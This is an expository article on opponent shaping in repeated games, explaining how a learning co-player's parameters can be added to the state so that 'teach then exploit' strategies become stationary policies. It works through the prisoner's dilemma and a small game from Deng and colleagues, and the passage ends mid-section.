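# When shaping a learning co-player counts as a fixed policy: augmented states and meta-games

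## Learning co-players and the idea of a fixed policy

In a repeated game, a player may cooperate until its partner has learned to cooperate, then defect and benefit until the partner stops cooperating. This only works on a partner that learns, meaning one that adjusts its strategy based on the rewards from earlier rounds. Opponent shaping, a line of research between game theory and machine learning, studies players, called shapers, that choose their moves partly to influence what another player learns. The other player is called the co-player, which is often a fairer term than "opponent" because shaping can leave both players better off.

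In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that learned this pattern while being rewarded only for its own total score. The agent began by reciprocating, so the learner scored more by cooperating than by defecting. Once the learner had become cooperative enough, the agent alternated between outright defection and an extortionate policy that gave the agent the larger share of the gains. To someone watching the moves, the agent's strategy would appear to change over time.

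### The game and the learner

Much of this research uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Lu and colleagues use these numbers, as did Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes them as years in prison, the traditional interpretation. Some papers use a positive scale. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, assign 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 to a lone defector, so their scores are not directly comparable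 with the others.

In the table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Defecting is therefore always better in a single round. But if both players reason this way, they get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes the payoff calculation because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy for doing so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a permanent cooperator earns −1 per round, while a permanent defector earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round. Foerster's group and Lu's group both use a discount factor of 0.96 per round, which gives permanent defection a weighted average payoff of −1.92.

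Tit-for-tat is an example of a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, five probabilities describe the policy of a player who remembers only the previous round: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For tit-for-tat, all five are 0 or 1. A learning program stores its policy as adjustable numbers, called policy parameters, and learns by changing them. Five parameters are enough for this one-round memory, but in games with images or text the parameters are the weights of a neural network.

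A co-player usually learns between episodes. An episode is one play of the repeated game, many rounds long, during which the policies don't change. The co-player then updates its parameters before the next episode begins. A trial is a series of episodes over which the co-player learns (Lu and colleagues call it a meta-episode, Lee and colleagues a lifetime). In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the learners updated 100 times per trial. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), where both players are language models, an episode lasts 20 rounds. The co-player updates after every episode, and the shaper updates only at the end of the trial.

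The standard co-player is the naive learner. After each episode it moves its parameters in the direction that would most increase its own payoff, on the assumption that the other player will carry on as before. Write $\phi_k$ for its parameters in episode $k$, $\pi_k$ for the shaper's policy in that episode, and $V(\pi_k,\phi)$ for the learner's average discounted payoff when it plays with parameters $\phi$ against $\pi_k$. The update is

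$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \alpha \, \nabla_{\phi} V(\pi_k, \phi)\big|_{\phi=\phi_k}$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\phi V$ gives the direction and steepness of improvement, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the learner moves.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the learner's only parameter is $p$, the probability that it cooperates in any round, regardless of the past. Against a player who always defects, the learner's payoff is $-2-p$. The slope is −1, so each update lowers $p$. Against a player who always cooperates, the payoff is $-p$. The slope is again −1, so $p$ falls just as fast. Against tit-for-tat, the payoff is $-1.92 + 0.92p$, so each update raises $p$. A shaper who wants a cooperative co-player therefore has to make its own cooperation conditional, at least while it is teaching. If the shaper switches to defection once $p$ has reached 1, $p$ falls gradually, by $\alpha$ per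 episode, and the learner's remaining cooperation keeps lowering its payoff during the decline.

Two naive learners do badly together. Each treats the other as a static part of the environment, and over 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, such pairs ended up averaging −1.98 a round, which is almost complete mutual defection.

### What makes a policy stationary

The usual model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process reached that state. In a partially observable Markov decision process,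 the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation whose probability depends on the state and the last action, and it has to act on its history of observations and actions, or on a summary of that history.

*An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) calls a policy stationary if the action at time $t$ depends on the state at time $t$ but not on $t$ itself. The action may be random, as long as the same state always gives the same probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) instead applies "stationary" to any decision rule that does not vary with time, and treats dependence on the current state alone as a separate property. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) requires both properties, and explains that when the next step depends only on the present state and action, an agent can restrict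 itself to stationary policies without losing reward. When the next step also depends on earlier history, a policy that uses that history may achieve a higher reward.

All these definitions take the state as given, but whether a policy is stationary depends on what the state includes. If the state contains the moves of the last round, tit-for-tat is stationary, because it always responds to the same moves in the same way. Someone who models each round as a new game with no state would have to describe the same behaviour as dependent on history.

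People who call a shaper's play non-stationary can mean different things. They may mean that it depends on the episode number, as in "reciprocate for 50 episodes, then defect". To follow this rule, a player only needs to count episodes. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call such a plan non-adaptive, since the player could write out the whole sequence of strategies before the first round.

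Or they may mean that it depends on past play, as in "defect for good once the co-player has cooperated in 90 of the last 100 rounds". The player then needs a record of earlier rounds. Deng and colleagues call a strategy adaptive if its moves can depend in this way on the other side's earlier actions.

The remaining possibility is a rule that depends on the current state of the co-player's learning, such as "reciprocate while the co-player's probability of cooperating is below 0.9, and defect while it is above". This rule uses the co-player's current parameters, not the date or the record, so the player must have some way of finding out those parameters.

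If the shaper knows the learner's starting point and speed exactly, all three rules could produce the same moves. But if the learner's step size is halved, a shaper following the calendar rule switches to defection before the co-player has learned much, while one following the rule tied to the learner's probability teaches for longer.

Machine-learning papers also call an environment "non-stationary", nearly always because another agent is learning. Garrido-Merchán points out that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process only while the other agents' policies stay unchanged. Once those agents learn too, the same action in the same situation can lead to different results from one episode to the next.

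### Committing and shaping

An inner policy is a policy for the underlying repeated game. A player makes a fixed commitment when it plays one inner policy throughout the trial, whatever the co-player has learned so far. The policy may still respond to moves, so playing tit-for-tat from the first episode to the last is a fixed commitment. A fixed commitment can also influence the learner. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method, the Good Shepherd, as the search for a fixed policy that shapes learners but does not itself learn while in use.

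Game theorists measure the worth of commitment by the Stackelberg value. One player, the leader, announces a mixed strategy, that is, fixed probabilities for its actions, and the other player, the follower, gives whatever reply pays it best. Deng and colleagues define the value as

$$V^{S} = \max_{x,\,b}\; u_{1}(x, b) \quad \text{subject to } b \text{ being a best response to } x,$$

where $x$ is the leader's mixed strategy, $b$ the follower's action and $u_1$ the leader's payoff. In a game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the leader's first action pays it 2 if the follower goes left and 4 if the follower goes right, and its second action pays 1 and 3. The follower gets 1 for answering the first action with left or the second with right, and otherwise nothing. With no commitment the leader plays its first action, which always pays one point more; the follower goes left, and the leader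 earns 2. Now let the leader commit to tossing a fair coin between its actions. The follower is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie by going right the leader averages 3.5. Tilting the coin very slightly towards the second action makes right the strictly better reply, at almost no cost.

*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) treats this value as the benchmark for a player who fully knows the other's payoffs and can commit. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a player can also get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against a learner by repeating a single mixed strategy over a long enough game. The proof requires the learner to be "no-regret", which means that in the long run its average payoff falls at most a vanishing amount below that of the best single action in hindsight.

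In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader's best payoff depends on what it can commit to. If it can commit only to a probability of cooperating in a single round, the follower defects regardless, so the leader gets at most −2. If it can commit to a policy for the whole repeated game, it can get at least −1 by playing tit-for-tat, provided the follower plays a best response.

Dynamic shaping means changing the inner policy as the co-player learns. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains why this could yield a higher payoff than any commitment. Each move alters the learner's accumulated experience, and a high-payoff sequence of moves may pass through states of experience that repeating a commitment strategy would never produce. Against the one-parameter learner, for example, constant defection never raises $p$ towards 1, while tit-for-tat raises it but then doesn't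 exploit it. A player who switches from tit-for-tat to constant defection gets a run of rounds with payoffs at or near 0, the best in the table.

Opponent shaping as a machine-learning method began with Foerster and colleagues' algorithm LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. An ordinary learner with parameters $\theta^1$ tries to improve $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, its payoff against the co-player's present parameters $\theta^2$. LOLA instead tries to improve $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the update the co-player will make next if it is a naive learner. Because that update depends on $\theta^1$, LOLA differentiates through it to compute how a small change in its own parameters would alter the co-player's next step, and how that would affect its own payoff. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −1.06 in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly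 by playing tit-for-tat.

However, LOLA looks only one update ahead, and an agent must look further ahead to build up a habit in its co-player over many episodes and exploit it later. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is why LOLA earned only −1.30 against a naive learner in their tests. Their own agent earned −0.51 and held the learner to −2.14, which is below the payoff for mutual defection.

LOLA changes its own parameters after every episode, so it isn't a fixed policy. Lu and colleagues' agent is harder to classify. Its inner policy changes from episode to episode, but the weights of the network that picks the inner policy stay the same for the whole trial. In the prisoner's dilemma, that network takes both players' latest policies as input and returns the policy to play next, so its output changes because its inputs change. The question is whether "teach first, exploit later" is a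 changing strategy or one fixed rule applied to a state that includes the learner.

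## How adding the learner to the state makes changing play stationary

Let $s$ be the state of the inner game, the underlying repeated game. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, $s$ is the pair of moves from the previous round. The co-player has parameters $\phi$, and the probability of each of its moves depends on $s$ and $\phi$. Suppose for the moment that it learns after every round, so its new parameters $\phi'$ depend only on its old ones and on the round just played:

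$$\phi' = f(\phi, s, a, b)$$

Here $a$ is the shaper's move, $b$ is the co-player's move and $f$ is the co-player's learning rule.

If the shaper tracks only $s$, the co-player's learning makes the shaper's environment non-stationary. Suppose both players cooperated in the last round and the shaper is about to cooperate again. A co-player that has spent a thousand rounds with a reciprocating partner might cooperate with probability 0.9, while one that has spent them with a defector might cooperate with probability 0.1, its last move having been a fluke. The state $s$ and the shaper's action $a$ are the same in both cases, but the probabilities of the next state differ. Those probabilities depend on earlier rounds that $s$ doesn't record, so $s$ alone doesn't give a Markov decision process.

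Now let the state be the pair $(s,\phi)$, an augmented state. Write $\pi_\phi(b \mid s)$ for the probability that the co-player makes move $b$, and $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ for the probability that the inner game then moves to $s'$. The transition probabilities are

$$P(s',\phi' \mid s,\phi,a) = \sum_b \pi_\phi(b \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s,a,b)\; \mathbf{1}[\phi' = f(\phi,s,a,b)]$$

where the last factor is 1 if $\phi'$ is what the learning rule produces and 0 otherwise. (If the learning rule is random, the probability of $\phi'$ takes its place.) Everything on the right depends on the present $s$, $\phi$ and $a$. The same goes for the shaper's expected reward, $\sum_b \pi_\phi(b \mid s)\,u(a,b)$, where $u$ is its payoff. The co-player still learns, but its learning is now the movement of one variable under a rule $f$ that stays the same.

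The earlier rule that switches between reciprocating and defecting at a cooperation probability of 0.9 is therefore a stationary policy on $(s,\phi)$, and the shaper's moves change because $\phi$ changes.

The learner usually updates between episodes. Partway through an episode, the next update depends on all the rounds played so far, so the state must also contain a record of them, or at least the part the update uses. Alternatively, a whole episode can count as one step, with the shaper's inner policy as the action, as in Lu and colleagues' work. For the naive learner of the previous section, $\phi_{k+1}$ then depends only on $\phi_k$ and the shaper's policy $\pi_k$.

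### Why a stationary policy is enough

The construction shows that some changing strategies are stationary on $(s,\phi)$. A standard theorem implies that, under certain conditions, a shaper loses nothing by keeping to such strategies. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove the theorem for processes with a finite or countable set of states, a finite set of actions, rewards between 0 and 1, no final step, and a discount factor below 1. In such a process, some stationary policy that never randomises achieves the highest value from every starting state among all policies, including those that randomise or use the entire past.

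The main step of the proof concerns what happens after one move. Suppose the process has just arrived in state $x'$, and a history-dependent policy has a plan for what to do next, given how it got there. Another policy could carry out the same plan from a fresh start in $x'$, by acting as though the earlier move had taken place. By the Markov property, the future rewards have the same distribution in both cases, so the best value attainable from $x'$ doesn't depend on the route. Calling this value $V^*$, we get the Bellman optimality equation,

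$$V^*(x) = \max_a \Big\{ r(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\, V^*(x') \Big\}$$

and a player who always picks an action that attains the maximum needs to know only $x$. When $x$ is $(s,\phi)$, the second term includes the value of shaping. A move that pays badly now can still be the best one if it shifts $\phi$ to where the shaper can earn more later.

Lecture notes from RL Theory, *The Fundamental Theorem*, reach the same result for finite processes by a route that also applies to policies that aren't optimal. For each state and action, add up the discounted probabilities that the player will be in that state and take that action at each step, and call the total $\nu(x,a)$. The policy's value is the sum of $\nu(x,a)\,r(x,a)$ over all states and actions, so two policies with the same $\nu$ are worth the same. Given any policy and any distribution over starting states, the rule

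$$\pi'(a \mid x) = \frac{\nu(x,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(x,a')}$$

has the same $\nu$ as the original and depends only on $x$. So a shaper following a calendar, such as "reciprocate for the first thousand rounds, then defect", has a stationary counterpart on $(s,\phi)$ with the same discounted value. The counterpart may have to randomise, where the calendar called for different moves in the same state at different dates. It is also tailored to the starting point, and a different starting $\phi$ may call for a different counterpart.

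Prisoner's dilemma payoffs run from −3 to 0, but adding 3 and dividing by 3 puts them between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, without changing which policy is best. The theorem also needs countably many states, and a real-valued $\phi$ can take uncountably many values. But if $\phi$ starts at a known value and $f$ isn't random, each round has only four possible outcomes, so $\phi$ can have at most $4^t$ different values after $t$ rounds. The states that can occur are then countable, and the theorem applies to them. A shaper that chooses a whole inner policy for each episode has a continuum of actions, which the theorem as stated excludes, but the theorem does cover a shaper that chooses from a finite set, such as tit-for-tat and constant defection.

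### Complete histories and smaller states

Any strategy becomes stationary if the state is the complete history of play, and this doesn't require knowing how the co-player learns. Agarwal and colleagues define a policy, in the most general sense, as a map from the history so far to action probabilities, so every policy is stationary on this state. That includes policies that depend on the round number, since the length of the history gives it. The state is also Markov, because the next history is the current one with a round added.

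This has little practical value. No history occurs twice in the same trial, so the requirement to treat the same state in the same way never constrains the player. Twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have $4^{20}$ possible histories, over a trillion, so a learning program would hardly ever meet a situation it had met before. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* proves that against an opponent with unbounded memory, no method can learn to play well from a reasonable amount of experience, where playing well means competing with what the best fixed sequence of policies would have earned.

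A state is sufficient if it and the player's action together determine the probabilities of everything that follows. The complete history is always sufficient, but often a much smaller state is too. For example, the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the player defects once, then defects forever. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, class it among the opponents that depend on the entire history, because that defection may have happened any number of rounds ago. But a single bit recording whether the player has ever defected is enough to predict everything grim trigger will do.

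The parameters of a naive learner work like this bit. A thousand rounds of experience affect its future behaviour only through their effect on $\phi$, and for a learner that remembers one round, $\phi$ is five numbers. If the learner is a neural network, $\phi$ may still be sufficient but could contain millions of numbers. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh call the design of compact Markov states "engineering work", and the researchers who first applied the idea to other agents made quite different choices.

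### Three earlier versions

Chakraborty and Stone studied opponents whose next move depends only on the last $k$ rounds of play, possibly with some randomness. They put those rounds in the state and called the player's problem an adversary-induced Markov decision process. After each round, the newest pair of moves replaces the oldest in the state, and only the opponent's next move is uncertain. In the prisoner's dilemma there are $4^k$ states.

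One of their test opponents, Godfather-lenient, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma as long as the other player has cooperated at least once in the last $k$ rounds. With $k=3$, a player can cooperate once, defect twice, and repeat. The opponent keeps cooperating, and the player averages −1/3 per round on the payoffs used here, compared with −1 for steady cooperation. The player's moves keep changing, but they follow a stationary rule based on the window of recent rounds. The player cooperates if its last two moves were defections and defects otherwise.

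A short window is no use against many of the learners that shapers face. Chakraborty and Stone classify Q-learners, which keep running estimates of what each action is worth, as opponents that depend on the entire history, along with no-regret learners. A player can also know that a small sufficient state exists without knowing which opponent it is facing. In their example, a player meets either an unconditional cooperator or grim trigger. Only a defection can distinguish the two, and against grim trigger that defection ends cooperation permanently.

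*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) presents the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, in which a state consists of the physical state of the world and a model of the other agent. The model has three components: the observations the agent has had so far, a function from those observations to the probabilities of its actions, and a description of how it receives observations. A learning agent fits this format well because its learning algorithm is part of the function, which stays fixed while the list of observations grows.

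Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make two assumptions to respect the other agent's autonomy. A player can't directly see the other agent's model, and can influence it only through what that agent observes. The player therefore needs a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. They prove that this belief is sufficient, meaning it summarises everything useful in the player's past observations. Their solutions are maps from beliefs to actions.

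This generality makes the optimal solution hard to compute. The other agent may have its own model of the player, which contains a model of the other agent, and so on. If the nesting never ends, computation can only approach the optimal solution. Even if the nesting stops at a finite depth, the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no algorithm can solve it in general over an infinite horizon.

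The active Markov game, which Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, is the version closest to the construction above. They combine the state of the environment with every agent's policy parameters. After each step, a possibly random rule updates each agent's parameters based on its old parameters and the latest transition (the state, actions, reward and next state). They study where this joint process settles in the long run, and have each agent maximise its average reward instead of a discounted sum, because an agent that discounts future rewards may pass up a better outcome that takes a long time to reach.

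The FURTHER algorithm searches for a fixed policy. In its equations, the value of a situation depends on the other agents' parameters, but the policy depends only on the environment's state. In the program, the policy also takes as input an estimate of the other agents' current strategies, because the agent can't observe their parameters. The program's fixed policy can therefore respond to a co-player's learning in a way that the policy in the equations can't.

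Kim and colleagues tested FURTHER against a Q-learner in a coordination game called Bach or Stravinsky, where each player prefers a different concert but both would rather go together. The Q-learner initially favoured Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach, earning nothing, until the Q-learner's estimated value for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach. From then on FURTHER earned 2 per round. A comparison method that modelled the co-player's learning but discounted future rewards often settled on Stravinsky. The experiment is good evidence that patience helps, but weaker evidence that tracking the learner does, since a player committed to Bach from the start would have made the same moves.

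### What the parameters leave out

Adding $\phi$ to the state is enough when the learner's updates depend only on the current state. Lu and colleagues give this condition for their own setting, where the game between episodes is a Markov decision process because every opponent they tested updates this way. Many ordinary learning programs would violate the condition if the state contained only policy parameters.

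Momentum is a simple example. Many optimisers don't just follow the latest gradient $g_k$, but keep a decaying sum of past gradients and move in that direction:

$$m_{k+1} = \beta m_k + g_k, \qquad \phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \alpha\, m_{k+1}$$

The one-parameter learner from the previous section cooperates with probability $p$ in every round, and its gradient is +0.92 against tit-for-tat and −1 against constant defection. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, a learner that has risen to $p = 0.5$ over a long series of episodes against tit-for-tat has momentum $m$ of about 9.2. One that has fallen to $p = 0.5$ over a long series against a defector has $m$ of about −10. If the shaper defects throughout the next episode, the first learner moves up to 0.507 and the second moves down to 0.490, even though they started with the same parameter and experienced the same play in that episode.

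Under constant defection, the first learner becomes more cooperative for six episodes before its cooperation starts to fall. A shaper that knew $m$ could exploit this delay, but one that knew only $p$ couldn't tell which learner it had. The sufficient state is therefore $(s,\phi,m)$. Remembering the last two values of $\phi$ would also suffice here, because their difference divided by $\alpha$ equals $m$.

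Learning-rate schedules cause a similar problem. Given the same gradient, a learner whose step size in episode $k$ is proportional to $1/k$ moves one hundredth as far in episode 100 as in episode 1. The state must therefore include the current step size, or the episode number from which the shaper can work it out. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, treat the adapting agent's strategy $y$ as the state of a system to be steered. In the basic case, $y_t = D(x_t, y_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the steering player's action. They consider policies that pick whichever action brings $y$ closest to a chosen target, so the action varies with $y$ while the rule stays fixed. If the response varies with time, they write $D_t$ in place of $D$. Adding $t$ to the state makes the response a single fixed function of $x_t$, $y_{t-1}$ and $t$.

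Some learners store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Two learners with identical parameters but different buffers will update differently, even after the same new episode, so the whole buffer belongs in the state. This can make the state very large. FURTHER trains on a replay buffer, so two FURTHER agents playing each other fit Kim and colleagues' definition of an active Markov game only if the buffers count as part of their parameters.

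Whether the state needs to include the shaper's own last policy depends on when the shaper observes the co-player's parameters. The shaper that Lu and colleagues trained observes the parameters from the previous episode. The co-player updates them before it plays again, and that update depends on what the shaper just did, so the state must include the shaper's last policy to determine the co-player's next one. If the shaper instead observed a naive learner's parameters after the update, the state wouldn't need to include the shaper's last policy.

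A shaper loses more by ignoring some of these variables than others. With $\beta = 0.9$, the influence of an old gradient on $m$ halves about every seven episodes, so a shaper loses little by ignoring momentum if it rarely changes its play. A replay buffer can preserve the effect of early episodes for much longer.

### Clocks

The theorem above assumes that play never ends, but trials in experiments do, and the best play changes as the last episode approaches. In that episode, the shaper has no later episodes in which to benefit from a cooperative co-player, so against the one-parameter learner it should defect in every round, whatever the value of $p$. With 80 episodes left and $p$ low, it may do better by teaching the learner to cooperate. The augmented state $(s,\phi)$ could be the same in both cases, so no stationary policy on that state can be optimal in both. *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming*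 (He and Cevher, 2024) gives the general rule that some stationary policy maximises an infinite-horizon objective, but a finite-horizon objective needs a policy that varies with time.

The remedy is to add the remaining time to the state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a process with a time limit as a stack of copies of the same process, one for each time step, where every action leads to the next copy. An agent without a clock can't tell the copies apart. In the paper's two-state example, the agent begins in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where it receives a reward of -1 per step. In an episode of ten steps, the best plan is to stay for nine and jump on the tenth. An agent that knows only whether it is in A or B can't carry out this plan, and does best never to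 jump. If the state also contains the number of steps left, the plan is a stationary policy of jumping if one step remains and otherwise staying.

Pardo and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated hopping robot rewarded for moving forward. When its input included the remaining time, the robot learned to hop efficiently, then throw itself forward and fall as time ran out. They note that if the time limit never varies, elapsed time works as well as remaining time, and the agent can measure it by counting steps.

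Lu and colleagues' trials have a fixed length, but their shaper for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't receive the episode number. While the co-player's parameters are still changing, they can roughly indicate how far the trial has run. But if both players' policies have settled by episode 60, the shaper can't distinguish episode 60 from episode 100, so it can't wait until the end to exploit the co-player.

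A shaper doesn't need to track how many episodes have passed if the trial has the same chance of ending after each one. The future return it can expect from a given $(s,\phi)$ is then the same at any point in the trial, and the probability of continuing acts as a discount factor.

Adding a clock to the state also makes any calendar rule formally stationary, since the rule is a fixed function of the episode number. But if $(s,\phi)$ is already sufficient and the theorem's conditions hold, the best policy with a clock does no better than the best one without it. The clock can raise the shaper's payoff only if the episode number affects something that $(s,\phi)$ leaves out, such as the co-player's step size or the number of episodes left.

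## A worked example: teaching a learner, then exploiting it

Deng and colleagues built a small game to show that a shaper can earn more than it would from any fixed commitment. The shaper has two moves and the learner three, so a reader can follow the whole course of play by hand. The shaper chooses the row and the learner the column, and each cell lists the shaper's payoff first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
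|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Where this example uses 0.1, the original game uses a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer. Fixing it at 0.1 simplifies the arithmetic and slightly lowers the shaper's payoff.

The shaper only makes a profit when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But a learner that expects Bottom does better with Mid, which pays it 1 instead of 0 and costs the shaper 2. If the shaper commits to playing Bottom with a fixed probability $q$, the learner's three actions pay it $0.1-1.1q$, $2q-1$ and 0, which gives these best replies:

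| Probability of Bottom | Learner's best reply | Shaper's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/11 | Left | 0 |
| Between 1/11 and 1/2 | Right | $4q-2$, which is below 0 |
| Above 1/2 | Mid | −2 |

At exactly 1/2, the learner is indifferent between Mid and Right, and the shaper gets 0 if the learner picks Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. The shaper can also get 0 by playing Top forever.

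### How the learner chooses

Give each of the learner's actions a score, equal to the total it would have earned if the learner had played it in every round so far:

$$\sigma_t(b) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} u_L(a_s, b)$$

Here $a_s$ is the shaper's move in round $s$ and $u_L$ is the learner's payoff. The scores depend only on the shaper's moves, so a shaper that knows the learner's payoffs can calculate the scores from a record of its own moves, without observing the learner's internal state.

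A no-regret learner's regret, which is the highest score minus what it actually earned, grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$.

A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose score is far behind another's. Formally, if action $i$ trails another action by more than $\gamma T$, the learner plays $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards 0 as $T$ grows. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including Hedge (also called multiplicative weights), which plays each action $b$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\sigma(b)}$ for some step size $\eta$.

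A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard. Take the record of its choices and rewrite it by a fixed substitution, such as "Mid wherever it played Right", leaving the shaper's moves as they were. The swap regret is the most that any substitution would have gained:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u_L(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u_L(a_t, b_t) \big]$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action. For a no-swap-regret learner, this too grows more slowly than $T$. Ordinary regret considers only substitutions that replace every action with the same one.

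### One thousand rounds

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest score. The shaper plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | Shaper | Learner | Scores at the end (Left, Mid, Right) | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | (50, −500, 0) | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | (0, −450, 0) | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | (−450, 0, 0) | 900 |

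Each round of Top adds 0.1 to Left's score and takes 1 from Mid's. Each round of Bottom takes 1 from Left's and adds 1 to Mid's. Left's lead of 50 therefore lasts for 50 rounds of Bottom. Right then leads for the remaining 450 rounds, because Mid has not yet made up its deficit from the first half and only draws level after the final round.

The total is 900, or 0.9 per round, compared with 0 for the best commitment. Scores are tied in rounds 1 and 551, and each unlucky tie-break would lower the shaper's total by at most 2 points.

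Switching from Top to Bottom earlier or later lowers the total. If the shaper switches after 400 rounds, it earns 720 from Right, but Mid catches up with 200 rounds left, and continuing to play Bottom loses 400 of those points. If it switches after 600 rounds, Left stays ahead for the first 60 rounds of Bottom, which leaves only 340 rounds against Right and a total of 680.

The learner's total payoff is 0. It earns 50 in the first half, loses 50 while it sticks with Left, and gets 0 from Right. Its regret is also zero, since Mid and Right both finish with a score of 0 and Left finishes far below. The exploitation does show up in its swap regret, because the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Mid in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right.

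A learner that always follows the leading score isn't a no-regret learner, because an opponent that keeps overturning a narrow lead can make it choose wrongly over and over. Hedge avoids this by randomising when scores are close. Against Hedge with a step size of 0.1, the same schedule earns the shaper about 730 on average. Most of the shortfall comes from the first half, where Left's lead over Right grows slowly. After 100 rounds of Top, Hedge still plays Right 27% of the time, and each time lowers the shaper's total by 2.

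Deng and colleagues prove that the schedule works against every mean-based learner if the game is long enough. They set the small payoff to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. After $\sqrt{\gamma}\,T$ rounds of Top, Left is ahead of Right by $\gamma T$, so by definition the learner then plays Left almost always. In the second half, it takes about $\sqrt{\gamma}\,T/2$ rounds of Bottom to erase Left's lead, and about $\gamma T$ more before Left is clearly behind. As $T$ grows, these delays take up a vanishing share of the game, and the shaper's average payoff per round approaches 1.

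### The schedule as a rule on the scores

"Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom" depends on the round number, but a rule that depends only on the scores produces the same moves. Each round of Top lowers the sum of Left's and Mid's scores by 0.9, and Bottom leaves the sum unchanged, so the shaper can play Top while the sum is above −450 and Bottom otherwise. This rule is a stationary policy on an augmented state, with the scores taking the place of the learner's parameters.

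The number −450 depends on the length of the game. Suppose the scores are (30, −300, 0), as they are after 300 rounds of Top. If the game lasts 1,000 rounds, the shaper should carry on with Top. Switching now would earn 540 by round 600, but by then Mid would have caught up, and from then on the shaper could only break even, by alternating between Top and Bottom. If the game lasts 600 rounds, the shaper should switch to Bottom immediately and earn 540. Continuing with Top until round 500 would leave it with only 100.

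The learner's scores are the same in both cases and show how many rounds have passed but not how many remain, so here too the shaper needs to know the number of rounds left. The shaper can write the game's length into the rule as a constant, as with −450, or add the number of rounds left to the state. The second option lets one rule cover both games: play Top until Mid's deficit is at least the number of rounds left, then play Bottom.

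The fixed schedule and this rule make identical moves when everything goes as planned, but differ when it doesn't. Suppose the learner starts with 100 points on Mid. Under both policies, the shaper loses about 180 in the opening rounds, while Mid still leads. The fixed schedule then switches at round 500, when Mid is only 400 points behind, so Mid catches up with 100 rounds left and the shaper ends with about 320. A shaper that reads the scores keeps playing Top until round 550 and ends with about 610.

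A shaper that can't read the scores could infer the head start from the learner's behaviour. Against Top, the learner switches from Mid to Left after 91 rounds, and a different head start would have changed when it switched. A shaper strategy that relies on this inference is adaptive in Deng and colleagues' sense.

For Hedge with a known, constant step size, the scores determine the probability of every action. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, points out that a mean-based learner in general may also use the current round, the order of past payoffs or some internal memory. The mean-based definition determines what such a learner does when one action has a clearly higher score than the rest, but the scores alone may not be a sufficient state when two actions are nearly tied.

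### Steering as a control problem

Deng and colleagues turn the search for the shaper's best plan into steering a point through space. The point starts at the origin, and its coordinates are the learner's $N$ scores, each divided by the number of rounds in the game. The learner plays action $b_j$ while coordinate $j$ is largest, so the space divides into one region for each learner action.

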